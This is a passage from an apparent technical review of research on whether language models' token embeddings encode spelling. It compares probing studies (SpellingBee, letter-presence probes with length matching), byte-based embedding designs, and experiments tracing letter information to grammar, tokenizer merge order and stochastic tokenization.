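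Another way to limit the probe's contribution is to hide the earlier letters from it. Hiraoka and Okazaki (2024), in *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens*, trained a separate MLP probe for each letter position from the first to the tenth, with only the embedding as input. On LLaMA2-7B, a much larger model than those in the SpellingBee experiments, the probes predicted 51% of letters correctly when positions were counted from the start of the token and 42% when they were counted from the end. If every letter had an independent 51% chance of being right, only 7% of four-letter tokens would be spelled correctly, whereas SpellingBee correctly spelled most of the short tokens in RoBERTa-Large.

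That comparison exaggerates the difference because the MLP probes were more accurate near the ends of a token than in the middle, and a token with one easily predicted letter probably has others. Still, the comparison is consistent with the idea that SpellingBee benefits from conditioning on the letters it has already generated. Training both kinds of probe on the same embeddings with the same filters would show how large that benefit is.

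### Giving a model the spelling in advance

Itzhak and Levy then asked whether spelling helps a model predict text. If it does, a model that starts with the spelling of every token should learn faster. They trained SpellingBee again but let the embeddings change, so that training encoded each token's spelling in its vector. To check this, they trained a fresh probe on the new vectors, and it spelled 93.5% of held-out tokens correctly. So a vector of this size can hold a full spelling in a form that SpellingBee can decode, but ordinary training evidently does not produce such vectors for most tokens.

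They used these vectors as the starting embeddings of a new RoBERTa-Large whose other weights were random. They trained it on English Wikipedia for 24 hours, about 16,000 steps, alongside an otherwise identical model that started with random embeddings. After the first 1,000 steps, the two models' validation losses (average cross-entropy) never differed by more than 0.01.

Itzhak and Levy took this to mean that the model did not use the added information, perhaps because the spelling it learns by itself is enough. Kaushal and Mahowald cite the result among their evidence that adding character information does not necessarily improve a model. But the experiment measured only the loss, not whether the model given this information spelled any better. Training could also have erased the information, since it could alter the embeddings from the first step, and the paper reports no probe of them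 afterwards. The information was also in a form that suited a six-layer probe, and the first layers of a new language model may have been unable to use it.

### Spelling bee embeddings

Rabe and colleagues reached a more favourable result in January 2026 with a method of a confusingly similar name. Spelling bee embeddings are not a probe but a change to the model's input. Besides the usual table with one vector per token, the model learns a table of 256 vectors, one for each possible byte (for English, in effect one per letter). The embedding of token $t$ is the mean of its ordinary vector and a scaled sum of its first 16 byte vectors:

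$$e_{\text{bee}}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(e_{\text{tok}}(t) + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} \text{RoPE}(e_{b_i}, i)\Big)$$

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates each byte vector by an amount that depends on the byte's position $i$ in the token. Without this rotation, "cat" and "act" would have the same byte sum. The constant $\alpha$ keeps the two parts at a similar size.

Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without the change, on the same text in the same order. The models had from about 40 to 800 million parameters. In the largest pair, the change lowered the test loss from 2.912 to 2.897. Across all sizes, they estimate that the change helps as much as using about 8% more computation. When a smaller pair was trained on ten times the usual amount of text, the gap in loss was 0.021 instead of 0.025.

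The largest models also did better on spelling tasks. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% for counting a letter in a word and from 10.3% to 16.2% for naming the letter at a given position. These scores are still low for a model whose input contains almost every letter. Neither model could reverse a word, and both tended to write it forwards.

The model with spelling bee embeddings scored higher on 16 of 19 standard benchmarks, but several of these gains mean little. The largest was on the Korean test KMMLU, where the score rose from 13% to 30%. The baseline score is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so the gain may reflect how the model formats its answers. On the coding test HumanEval, the gain is one more solved problem out of 164. The gains on easy science questions are more believable. For example, scores rose from 67.6% to 71.6% on SciQ and from 51.7% to 53.9%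 on the easier part of ARC.

Another change to the architecture, which *The Strawberry Problem* (2025) proposes, also significantly improved character-level reasoning, according to the paper.

### Why the results might differ

Part of the disagreement is about how large a difference in loss must be to matter. Itzhak and Levy treat a gap of up to 0.01 as negligible, while Rabe and colleagues treat a reduction of 0.015 as useful. The losses come from different tasks and vocabularies, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but both effects are small.

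Correct spelling also accounts for less of the newer gain than one would expect. Rabe and colleagues trained a version of the largest model in which every token received the spelling of another, randomly chosen token. Its loss was 2.901, so the model kept 0.011 of the 0.015 improvement even with wrong spellings. Removing the position information also barely changed the loss (2.899). Most of the gain in loss must come from another part of the design, possibly the sharing of byte vectors among many tokens. Correct spelling adds only about 0.004, which would have been too small to notice by the standard of the 2021 experiment. The paper reports only the loss for the version with wrong spellings, so it is unclear whether that version keeps the benchmark gains, though it presumably loses the improvement in letter counting.

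For spelling tasks, the most important difference is probably that spelling bee embeddings keep the byte information in the input. The model recomputes the byte sum for every token, both in training and in use, so the spelling remains available as long as the byte vectors stay distinct. In the 2021 experiment, the byte information was only a starting point that training could erase.

The information also differs in form. A given letter always enters the model as the same byte vector, rotated for its position, so what a layer learns about *b* in one token can carry over to others. SpellingBee's training did not require the embeddings to store a letter the same way in every token.

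The models also differed in vocabulary size and training objective. RoBERTa has about 50,000 tokens and learns to fill in gaps using the text on both sides. Rabe and colleagues used GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and trained their models to predict the next token. A larger vocabulary contains more rare tokens, whose spelling is harder to learn from context, and Rabe and colleagues expect the benefit to disappear when the vocabulary is very small.

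The best way to separate these explanations would be to start a model with byte-sum embeddings and then let training change each token's vector freely, but neither paper reports this experiment. If the advantage on spelling tasks vanished, that would suggest it probably depends on each vector remaining a sum of byte embeddings throughout training.

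## Detecting single letters in token embeddings

SpellingBee can use what it has learned about English spelling to fill in the rest of a partly known word. A probe that only predicts whether a token contains a particular letter, such as *y*, has much less opportunity to do this. Kaushal and Mahowald probed for every letter of the alphabet this way in the first of three experiments, and reported a score of 93.7 out of 100 for GPT-J's embeddings. The embeddings do reveal letters, but 93.7 is almost certainly too high for the alphabet as a whole, and token length can account for part of any such score.

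### Twenty-six probes

For each model, Kaushal and Mahowald trained 26 MLP probes, one per letter, with the same balancing, split and random-vector control as for *y*. They ignored case, so "Cat" counted as containing a *c*. They repeated this on five different splits and reported the average F1.

| Embeddings | Parameters of the model | F1, trained embeddings | F1, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
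| GPT-J | 6 billion | 93.7 | 48.4 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 86.4 | 47.3 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 84.3 | 52.3 |
| BERT, cased | 110 million | 78.5 | 47.1 |
| BERT, uncased | 110 million | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| GloVe, 300 entries | – | 67.6 | 49.6 |
| GloVe, 100 entries | – | 66.0 | 50.3 |
| LXMERT (text and images) | – | 62.4 | 53.9 |

GloVe, again the stricter baseline, scores 67.6, presumably because meaning and grammar are related to spelling. GPT-J scores another 26 points higher.

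The largest model did best, but size cannot explain the whole ranking. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are barely larger than BERT but score 6 to 9 points higher. Kaushal and Mahowald suspect that the tokenizer contributes. RoBERTa and GPT-2 share a tokenizer that gives a word different tokens depending on whether a space precedes it.

### Other scripts and longer strings

To find out whether the result is specific to English, Kaushal and Mahowald probed Multilingual BART, a model with 610 million parameters. The probes scored 81.4 for Cyrillic letters, 81.0 for Latin, 78.6 for Devanagari and 76.4 for Arabic, with controls between 39 and 52. The differences between scripts mean little, since the Arabic score has a standard deviation of 10.5. All four scores may also be somewhat too high, because in this experiment they could not keep all forms of a word in either the training set or the test set.

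They also tested whether GPT-J's embeddings reveal longer strings. The probe received two embeddings, for example those of *ome* and *some*, and predicted whether the first token occurs inside the second. For each token that does, the researchers added another of the same length that does not. The probe scored 86.6, but its control on random vectors scored 70.0. Even with random vectors, a probe can memorise that some tokens, such as *en*, occur inside many others and that some, such as *emies*, occur inside very few. The trained embeddings therefore account for only about 17 of the 37 points by which the probe beat chance.

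### Easy and hard cases

Kaushal and Mahowald broke down GPT-J's results by letter position to look for the source of its letter knowledge. The probes found 95.2% of letters in first position and 94.5% in second, and recall fell only slowly at later positions. This suggests that the knowledge doesn't come mainly from the many alphabetical lists in training text. Those lists put words with the same first letter next to each other, so learning from them should make the first letter much easier to detect than the rest.

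The probes did slightly better on rare tokens than on frequent ones, although the trend was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). If the model had also learned spellings from text that writes words out letter by letter, as in "t h e", frequent tokens should have been easier, because rare ones seldom appear in this form.

The probes did better on short tokens than on long ones. Kaushal and Mahowald suggest that this is because the embedding of a short token has to encode the presence of fewer letters, only two in the case of *be*.

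The probes did best on rare letters, with F1 scores above 93 for *j*, *w*, *x*, *q* and *z*, and worst on the vowels *u*, *a*, *o* and *e*, with scores between 83 and 86.

### Does 93.7 describe the whole alphabet?

These last figures are incompatible with an average of 93.7. Suppose that each of the four vowels scored 86 and that only the five rare letters scored above 93. Even if those five had perfect scores and the other 17 letters scored exactly 93, the average would be

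$$\frac{4 \times 86 + 17 \times 93 + 5 \times 100}{26} \approx 93.3$$

A realistic average would be lower, since it is unlikely that every letter reached its upper limit.

Sato and Sasano (2026) offer an explanation in a footnote to *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* They compared the published scores for GPT-J, GPT-2 and BERT with a chart of the scores for each letter in the same paper, and concluded that the published scores are for *z* alone. If so, the headline figure is the score for one of the easiest letters to detect.

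Sato and Sasano ran the test again for all letters, and their probes were correct in 88.0% of cases for GPT-J, 79.4% for GPT-2 and 69.1% for uncased BERT. The models rank in the same order as before, but each figure is 5 to 8 points lower.

Their 88.0% measures accuracy rather than F1, and it pools the test tokens of all letters instead of weighting each letter equally, so it is not simply a corrected version of the 93.7. Pooling gives more weight to common letters, including the difficult vowels. Judging by the letter scores in the text of the 2022 paper, its true average for GPT-J is between 87 and 93.

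### Token length as a clue

Sato and Sasano raise a second objection, which applies even to a correct average. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can do better than chance by detecting length. Suppose each letter of a token is an *e* with probability 0.12, independently of the others. A token of $n$ letters then contains at least one *e* with probability

$$P(\text{contains } e) = 1 - (1 - 0.12)^n$$

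which is 32% for three letters and 72% for ten. In a vocabulary made up of equal numbers of three-letter and ten-letter tokens, a probe that answers yes for every long token and no for every short one is right about 70% of the time. It knows nothing about *e*.

Balancing the data does not solve this problem, because tokens with *e* are still longer on average even when there are equal numbers of tokens with and without it. The control on random vectors does not detect the problem either, because random vectors contain no information about length.

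Token length is a weaker predictor of whether a token contains a rare letter. If the letter's probability is 0.001 instead of 0.12, the best guess based on length is right about 64% of the time after balancing.

Sato and Sasano removed token length as a clue by choosing tokens without the letter to match the length distribution of the tokens with it. Their comparison includes nanoGPT, a small GPT-style model they trained themselves.

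| Embeddings | Accuracy, lengths not matched | Accuracy, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-2 | 79.4% | 75.5% |
| BERT, uncased | 69.1% | 67.1% |
| nanoGPT | 69.6% | 66.7% |

The loss is much smaller than the 20 points in the example, because real vocabularies are not split between very short and very long tokens, and because length adds nothing when a probe can already detect the letter. GPT-J's 84.0% is still strong evidence that its embeddings contain something closely related to letters. BERT's 67.1% is much weaker evidence, since chance is 50%.

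Matching also confirms that long tokens are harder. For nanoGPT, accuracy was 80.4% on tokens of up to three letters, 66.7% on five-letter tokens and 62.3% on tokens of seven or more letters, which make up 43% of the vocabulary.

Token length also casts doubt on another of Kaushal and Mahowald's findings, that GPT-J's probes did better than chance even on letters ten or more places into a token. Every token with such a letter is long, so a probe that tends to predict that a letter is present in long tokens would get these cases right without detecting the letter. Recall cannot reveal this bias because it does not count false positives.

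Matching lengths does not remove the link between letters and grammar. The four tokens that GPT-J's probe most confidently classified as containing a *y* were "lly", "selectively", "subtly" and "mechanically", which all end in "-ly", as many adverbs do. But grammar cannot explain most of the result, because probes given only grammatical labels averaged at most 61 in Kaushal and Mahowald's second experiment.

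Sato and Sasano also do not say whether they kept the forms of a word together when they split the data. If they separated the forms, even the matched accuracies may be slightly too high.

### Length and letter positions

The objection about length holds only if a token's length can be predicted from its embedding. Hiraoka and Okazaki tested this by training MLP probes to predict the number of letters in a token. The root-mean-square error was 0.6 letters for LLaMA2-7B, 1.2 for BERT and 3.1 for Word2Vec, an older set of word vectors. A probe for *e* can therefore estimate length well from a modern model's embeddings.

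The model seems to make poor use of this information. Hiraoka and Okazaki prompted LLaMA2-7B-chat to complete a sentence with the number of characters in a word. Its answers scored an F1 of 21, whereas a probe on the model's vectors for whole words scored 46. The two tests used different word lists, but the prompts used the 1,000 most frequent words, which should have been easier.

When Hiraoka and Okazaki tested letter positions counted from the start of the token, probes reached 51% accuracy for LLaMA2-7B, 39% for BERT and 21% for Word2Vec. They ran no control on random vectors, so Word2Vec is the best available indication of what a probe can achieve with little spelling information.

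The highest score these probes can reach is also uncertain. They named only 84% of letters correctly from the whole-word vectors of CANINE, a model that reads individual characters and so should make the task easy. LLaMA2's score of 51% may therefore understate how much information about letters its embeddings contain.

Hiraoka and Okazaki concluded that embeddings store which characters a token contains but not where they are. Their evidence that embeddings store the characters came from a substring test similar to Kaushal and Mahowald's, in which LLaMA2-7B scored 99.9. However, Word2Vec scored 99.7, which suggests that the test was too easy. Hiraoka and Okazaki trained the probe on balanced data but evaluated it on all possible pairs of tokens, and in nearly all of these the first token does not occur in the second. They also used a weighted F1, which counts the yes and no cases in proportion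 to their numbers, so the score depends almost entirely on the no cases.

If one pair in 1,000 were a real match, a probe that always answered no would score 99.85. The near-perfect scores therefore provide almost no information about substrings. Kaushal and Mahowald's score of 86.6, against a control of 70.0, is more informative.

The second half of the conclusion is also too strong. Naming the right letter half the time, from at least 26 options, requires considerable information about position. Hiraoka and Okazaki attribute the good results for the last two letters to grammatical endings such as "-ly", so some of that success may again come from part of speech.

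### Meaningful and meaningless parts of words

If embeddings encode letters partly because spelling is related to meaning and grammar, a model should recognise the "dis" in "dislike" more easily than the "sl". In *Beyond the Spelling Miracle*, Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia, a family of open models that share one tokenizer. They asked whether a string of one to six letters occurs in a word, specifying the start, middle or end. They compared morphemes (prefixes, roots and suffixes) with other strings.

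Ciaccio and colleagues briefly trained the whole model to answer yes or no, rather than probing frozen embeddings, so all layers could contribute. They used about 5,300 questions on 200 words for training and 1.2 million questions for testing. Many of the words consisted of several tokens, and the researchers set aside the questions that a model could answer by matching tokens, such as whether *ously* occurs in a word that the tokenizer splits into *consci* and *ously*. Copies of the models with random weights, given the same training, did no better than always giving the same answer, so the brief training did not itself teach the models to spell.

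The largest model, with 1 billion parameters, had the following F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Place in the word | Single letters, simple words | Meaningless strings, derived words | Morphemes, derived words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| End | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All places | – | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Overall, the model recognised morphemes better than meaningless strings (0.91 versus 0.81). Part of this gap comes from where the strings occur in words. About 69% of the meaningless strings were in the middle, the hardest position, while 64% of the morphemes were at the end. When strings in the same position are compared, the model recognised morphemes much better than meaningless strings in the middle, where morphemes are mostly roots, slightly better at the end, and no better at the start.

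Morphemes may also have an advantage because they are common strings. Kaushal and Mahowald's control showed how well a probe can score by answering yes for common strings, and a model could do the same here. Ciaccio and colleagues provide a fairer comparison for a few strings that are morphemes in some words but not in others, such as the "er" in "faster" and in "corner". All four models they tested did better on "er" and "y" when these were suffixes. For prefixes, only the smallest model generally benefited. So meaning seems to help with some endings, but its effect is smaller than the 10-point gap suggests.

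For single letters, the drop from 0.97 at the start of a word to 0.77 in the middle is much steeper than the slow decline that Kaushal and Mahowald found in GPT-J. The models and methods differ, and F1, unlike recall, also penalises false positives.

Ciaccio and colleagues found that models had the most trouble recognising morphemes in frequent words, which tend to be single tokens. When words were grouped by frequency, the largest model's score rose with the average number of tokens per word (rank correlation 0.85). That fits the idea that letters are obscured within a token, so splitting a word into several tokens exposes more of its structure. The researchers also tested versions of the models saved during training. The ability first appeared once the models had trained on between 64 million and 1 billion tokens, at about the same point for all model sizes, and the models learned suffixes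 earlier than the beginnings of words.

### Neighbours in newer embedding tables

GPT-J dates from 2021. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) examined the embedding tables of six newer open models, from 2024 and 2025: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-1B, DeepSeek-V3-Base, GPT-OSS-120B and SmolLM2-135M. For each of 20 words, such as "run" and "nation", he found the five tokens with the most similar embeddings, without training probes. Before comparing the vectors, he subtracted the table's average vector from each, because a component common to all tokens would make every pair look similar.

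The nearest neighbours were often the same word in another form. For "run", the neighbours in DeepSeek's table were all versions of "run" with different capital letters, spaces or punctuation, not "runs" or "runner". On average across the six models, 54% of neighbours were a different word. The share was 100% in random tables and 92% for vectors that Shravan computed directly from each token's bytes. Ten of the 20 words belong to families in which words split into several tokens distort the result. Without those ten words, 32% of neighbours in the trained tables were a different word, compared with 90% for the byte-based vectors.

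Twenty words are a small sample, and Shravan's paper proposes the byte-based vectors as a replacement for ordinary embeddings. But the pattern appeared in all six models, and it confirms that researchers probing current models need to keep all variants of a word together in either the training set or the test set.

The neighbours also suggest that spelling is not the main factor in how similar two embeddings are. The embeddings of "run" and "RUN" are close even though the tokens have no bytes in common, and they are closer than those of "run" and "runs", which differ by only one letter.

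Letter probes can succeed despite this because similarity depends on the whole vector, whereas a probe can use a small part of it. If letters accounted for 2% of a vector's squared length, two otherwise unrelated tokens with identical letters would have a cosine similarity of only 0.02, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. That is too low to make them neighbours, but a probe could still detect their letters by using only that 2%.

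## How letter information gets into embeddings during training

Training adjusts an embedding only to improve the model's predictions of text, so it can carry information about a token's letters only if the token's spelling is related to the contexts in which the token appears. Researchers have found several such relationships, from grammatical endings to side effects of the tokenizer. In small models, each seems to make letters partly readable. It is still unclear whether they also explain the much higher scores of large models.

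### Grammar

In their second experiment, Kaushal and Mahowald tested how well a probe can detect letters from grammar alone. They replaced each token's embedding with labels for its part of speech and for the kind of name it might be, such as a person's, and trained the 26 letter probes on these labels. They tried four taggers to produce the labels. SpaCy, a standard language-processing library, gives each token fixed labels. The other three are neural networks that give a probability for every label.

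| Source of the labels | Average F1 | *s* | *y* | *e* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 49.7 | 40.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| SpaCy | 52.3 | 64.6 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 43.8 |
| BERT, trained on sentences | 55.0 | 60.7 | 60.4 | 57.8 | 56.5 |
| BERT, trained on single tokens | 59.8 | 70.3 | 67.2 | 64.6 | 57.5 |
| GPT-J's embeddings | 61.2 | 66.8 | 64.9 | 62.3 | 53.5 |

Grammar is most useful for predicting *s*, which marks plurals and some verb forms, and *y*, which ends many adverbs and adjectives. But grammar cannot be the main source of GPT-J's letter knowledge, because the two sets of probes do best on different letters. Probes on GPT-J's full embeddings did best on rare letters such as *q* and *w*, which are among the hardest to predict from grammar, and worst on vowels, including *e*, which is among the easiest.

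The average of 61.2 may overstate the contribution of grammar, because that tagger computes its probabilities from GPT-J's embeddings and could pass on other information from them, including traces of letters. SpaCy's fixed labels avoid this problem, but SpaCy works on whole words and is poorly suited to fragments such as *ictionary*, so its 52.3 is probably too low.

### One word, many tokenizations

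Kaushal and Mahowald's other proposal starts from the fact that a tokenizer cuts the same word in different ways. Here is how GPT-J's tokenizer treats some forms of "dictionary", with an underscore for a space before the word:

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| _dictionary | *_dictionary* |
| dictionary | *d*, *ictionary* |
| _dictionaries | *_diction*, *aries* |
| dictionaries | *d*, *iction*, *aries* |
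| dicionary (misspelled) | *d*, *icion*, *ary* |

These five strings use eight different tokens. A model predicts text better if it treats the strings as forms of one word. It could learn each connection separately, but encoding the letters of every token would be more general, because it would also work for splits absent from the training data.

Variation in tokenization can matter only if it is common. Kaushal and Mahowald searched a sixth of the Pile, GPT-J's training text, for 466 frequent long words and found an average of 213 tokenizations per word. Correct spellings with different capitalization and spacing account for about 18 of these. Most of the rest probably come from misspellings.

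They then trained word vectors on 1.1 billion characters of the Pile while varying the tokenization. They used CBOW, an older method that learns one vector per token by predicting a token from its neighbours. With a set probability, they replaced a word's standard split with a random split into valid tokens. For example, "schematics" is normally split into *sche*, *mat*, *ics*, but a random split might be *schema*, *tics*.

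| Tokenization | Share of words split at random | F1 of letter probes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 0% | 63.2 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 5% | 66.0 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 10% | 65.6 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 20% | 64.2 |
| GPT-J's tokenizer | 50% | 62.3 |

A little variation raises the score, but by at most 2.8 points. With more variation the score falls, and Kaushal and Mahowald suggest this is because the corpus is too small to still provide enough examples of each token.

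The gain may have a simpler explanation than the proposed mechanism, which is that random splits put more pieces of the same word next to each other. CBOW learns from neighbouring tokens, and the spelling of one piece restricts the spelling of the next. The proposed mechanism is also doubtful because CBOW has no layers that could combine the letters of several tokens into a word. However, the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

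Later work has tried the idea on transformers. In *StochasTok* (2025), models pretrained with randomly varied tokenization quickly reached near-perfect accuracy on six types of question about the parts of words, while models with ordinary tokenization never reached high accuracy. A follow-up, *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), also found that such pretraining substantially improved accuracy on these kinds of questions, which include counting and detecting letters. Both results concern the models' answers, so they support the claim that varied tokenization teaches a model about letters but don't show whether the model stores what it learns in its embeddings or elsewhere.

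### Retraining on altered text

To find where letter information comes from, Sato and Sasano removed possible sources of it from the training text. They trained nanoGPT, their small 12-layer model, on about 13 billion tokens of web text and on altered versions of that text. They then ran the letter-presence task on the embeddings, matching token lengths so that chance accuracy was 50%.

One alteration, word substitution, assigns each vocabulary item its own random string and uses it every time the item occurs. This keeps the grammar and meaning of sentences but makes spelling arbitrary, so "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer look alike. The other, character perturbation, replaces every letter at random each time, so even two occurrences of "she" differ. For each text, some models were trained with a BPE tokenizer and others with whole words as tokens.

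| Text | Example | Accuracy, BPE | Accuracy, whole words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | she dreams she is dreaming | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Word substitution | wij gkaswd wij dj qwmmfans | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Character perturbation | xwe kmdaws dmj ie dkjrumez | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The cleanest comparison is between normal and substituted text with whole words as tokens, because the substitution then only renames the vocabulary. The model receives the same sequence of numbers in both cases, so it should learn the same embeddings. Only the spellings that the probe has to predict change. The fall from 61.2% to 50.0% therefore means the probe's entire success depended on links in English between how a word is spelled and how people use it.

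Sato and Sasano describe these as associations between form and meaning, and grammatical endings are one example. But the comparison also covers explicit spelling information, because web text contains alphabetical lists and words written out letter by letter, and the substitution scrambles these too.

With BPE, the same substitution lowers accuracy by 12.9 points, but this comparison is harder to interpret. Random strings have no spelling patterns, so the substitution also removes any clues in one piece of a word about the next. It can change where the tokenizer splits words, too.

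The most surprising result is the 58.2% for character perturbation with BPE. Sato and Sasano had expected about 50%, because this text has no spelling regularities. The letter information must therefore come from the tokenizer itself.

This score is also odd because it is higher than the 53.8% for word substitution, which preserves much more of the language. A likely reason is that substituted words recur, so BPE can turn the common ones into single tokens. Long strings almost never recur in the perturbed text, so the tokenizer cuts most words into short pieces. Short tokens are easier to probe, and they create more token boundaries, which carry information about letters. If so, the 8.2 points above chance do not measure how much the tokenizer contributes on normal text.

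### How merge order gives letters away

BPE applies its merges in a fixed order of priority. Sato and Sasano illustrate the effect of this order with the string *abcd* after a space. Suppose that the highest-priority merge joins the space to *a*. What happens next depends on whether *b* + *c* ranks above *c* + *d* or below it:

| Stage | *b* + *c* ranks higher | *c* + *d* ranks higher |
|---|---|---|
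| Start | _ · a · b · c · d | _ · a · b · c · d |
| After joining the space to *a* | _a · b · c · d | _a · b · c · d |
| After the next merge | _a · bc · d | _a · b · cd |
| Final tokens | *_a*, *bcd* | *_ab*, *cd* |

If *b* + *c* ranks higher, the token *cd* can never directly follow *_ab*, because the tokenizer would have joined *b* to *c* first. More generally, a pair of letters that merges early is seldom split between two tokens, so tokens that end in *b* rarely come right before tokens that start with *c*.

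A language model trained to predict the next token learns these restrictions even when the text is random. Tokens that end in *b* have similar sets of likely and unlikely successors, so their embeddings have something in common. A probe can use this to detect *b*, although the model has learned only which tokens follow which.

To test this explanation, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer whose vocabulary contains every string of one to three lowercase letters, with and without a leading space (36,556 tokens). They shuffled the merge order so that it could not reflect any property of the training text. They then trained nanoGPT on perturbed text split by this tokenizer, and a probe on its embeddings reached 62.4% accuracy. When they replaced each token in the text with a random one of the same length, keeping leading spaces, and trained again, accuracy fell to 50.1%.

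This is good evidence that merge order alone can make letters readable. The random replacement probably removes differences in token frequency as well as patterns between neighbouring tokens, but in random text the merges produce both. Sato and Sasano also found that letter pairs with a lower merge priority occurred more often at token boundaries, as the explanation predicts.

Accuracy depends strongly on where the letter is:

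| Type of token | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a leading space | 49.8% | 54.4% | 90.6% |
| Without a leading space | 73.8% | 61.2% | 72.5% |

Letters next to another piece of the same word are the easiest to detect. In a token without a leading space, the first letter borders on the piece before it and the third often borders on the piece after it, while the second borders on neither. In a token with a leading space, the first letter always joins the space before any other merge, whatever the letter is, so the merge order reveals nothing about it. (The paper's text calls the accuracies for the first and second letters after a space high, which contradicts its own figures. The explanation it gives fits tokens without a leading space, so this is probably a slip.)

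The effect is likely to be weaker in ordinary English than 62.4% suggests. The artificial tokens have at most three letters, so most of their letters are close to a boundary. Ordinary tokens are often much longer, and many are whole words with no boundary inside them.

### Spelling patterns between neighbouring pieces

English spelling creates similar restrictions. For instance, *ck* rarely starts a word and usually follows a short vowel, so if a word's first piece ends in a consonant, the next piece is unlikely to start with *ck*.

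To study this without BPE merges, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer that splits every word into groups of three letters, starting from the left. For example, "enterprise" becomes *_ent*, *erp*, *ris* and *e*. They trained nanoGPT on normal text with this tokenizer and compared the resulting model with the BPE version, testing only tokens of up to three letters.

| Tokenizer | Word-initial pieces | Later pieces | All |
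|---|---|---|---|
| Three-letter groups | 50.1% | 80.3% | 68.3% |
| BPE | 75.3% | 86.2% | 80.4% |

Sato and Sasano attribute the 30.2-point gap between later and word-initial pieces to spelling patterns, because only a later piece has another piece of the same word before it. They attribute the 25.2-point gap between the tokenizers on word-initial pieces to BPE's merge rules.

The 80.3% is convincing evidence that neighbouring pieces reveal letters, since this tokenizer has no merge order. The 50.1% is harder to explain, because a word-initial piece often has a piece after it, and English spelling restricts that piece too. In the experiment on random text, the third letter of such a token was the easiest of all to detect, and only the following piece could have revealed it. Words of up to three letters also stay whole under this tokenizer, so their meaning and grammar should have helped the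 probe a little. Something other than the missing preceding piece must be keeping accuracy at chance.

The 25.2-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of merge rules either, because the two tokenizers produce different tokens. Many of BPE's short word-initial tokens are complete words or common prefixes with a fairly consistent meaning, while a three-letter piece such as *_ent* occurs in words with little in common, such as "enterprise", "entire" and "entry". BPE also splits related forms of a word in varying ways, as with "dictionary", whereas the three-letter tokenizer always cuts at the same places. Meaning and variable tokenization could account for some of the gap.

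### Meaning and grammar in whole words

The model with whole-word tokens has no boundaries inside words, yet probes on its embeddings were 61.2% accurate. Sato and Sasano tested two possible reasons.

Words with similar letter combinations sometimes have related meanings. "Slip", "slide" and "slope" all involve sliding, and "grab", "grasp" and "grip" all involve holding. Related words tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe that has learned from "slip" and "slide" that a region of the space contains words with *l* may also correctly predict that "slope" contains *l*. To remove this advantage, Sato and Sasano split the data by the letter next to the one they were probing for. For example, if the training words contained *l* after *s*, the test words contained it after other letters.

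The other reason is grammar, which they tested by changing the training text itself. Lemmatization replaces inflected forms with the dictionary form, so "walked" becomes "walk". Stemming also removes endings that form new words, such as *-ful* and *-tion*.

| Condition | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words, normal text | 61.2% | – |
| Split by the preceding letter | 57.3% | −3.9 |
| Split by the following letter | 57.8% | −3.4 |
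| Lemmatized text | 58.2% | −3.0 |
| Stemmed text | 57.3% | −3.9 |

Splitting by neighbouring letters removes more than sound-related meaning. In "slip", "slips" and "slipped", the *l* always follows *s*, so the new split keeps these forms together. Sato and Sasano do not say that the ordinary split kept them together. If it didn't, part of the drop may occur because test words no longer have their own inflected forms in the training data. The new split can also separate words by grammatical ending. For *y*, it can put words ending in *-ly* on one side and those ending in *-ty* on the other.

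The results for lemmatization and stemming have a different problem. These steps remove inflected forms from the vocabulary, so the probes no longer test words like "walks", in which grammar makes the *s* easy to predict. Average accuracy could therefore fall even if the embeddings of the remaining words were no worse. Testing both models on the same list of dictionary forms would show whether those embeddings got worse.

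The drops for these two conditions may also be measured from the wrong baseline. The introduction to this part of the paper says the models use whole words, but the description of the grammar experiment says they use BPE. If they use BPE, the right baseline is 66.7%, and the drops are 8.5 and 9.4 points instead of 3.0 and 3.9.

If the probes used whole words, they still reached 57.3% on stemmed text, so something other than common endings must link spelling to use. One possibility is a word's origin. For example, English scientific terms from Greek often contain *ph* and appear in similar contexts.

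### When the information appears

Letter information accumulates from early in training. Sato and Sasano probed nanoGPT on normal text at five training checkpoints, and accuracy rose from 61.4% at the first to 66.7% at the last. About two thirds of the final margin over chance was already present at the first checkpoint, which came after about 2.6 billion tokens if the checkpoints were evenly spaced. Accuracy for BERT-Tiny, a smaller model with two layers, rose from 55.2% to 60.8% over 18 checkpoints, with slower growth towards the end.

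These curves do not show which clue the models learned first, because Sato and Sasano report checkpoints only for normal text, where all the clues are mixed together. Probing the checkpoints of the models trained on altered text would show, for example, whether the effects of merge order appear before those of grammar.

Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, tracked a related ability, sensitivity to English spelling rules, in Pythia-160M during training. He measured the gap in bits per byte (fewer bits mean better prediction) between real words and strings that break those rules. Tokenizers cut the illegal strings into more tokens than real words, which makes them harder to predict even for an untrained model. After a statistical correction for the number of tokens, the gap grew during training from 1.48 bits to 1.85. In a subset of strings with equal numbers of tokens, it grew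 from 2.93 to 3.80. Without these controls, the gap shrank from 5.88 to 4.38, which would misleadingly suggest that the model became less sensitive to spelling.

The corrected figures still show a large gap at the start of training, when the model's weights are random and contain no information about English. The corrections have evidently not removed every difference between the strings, so only the growth in the gap is evidence of learning. In the statistically corrected version, the gap grows by 0.37 bits.

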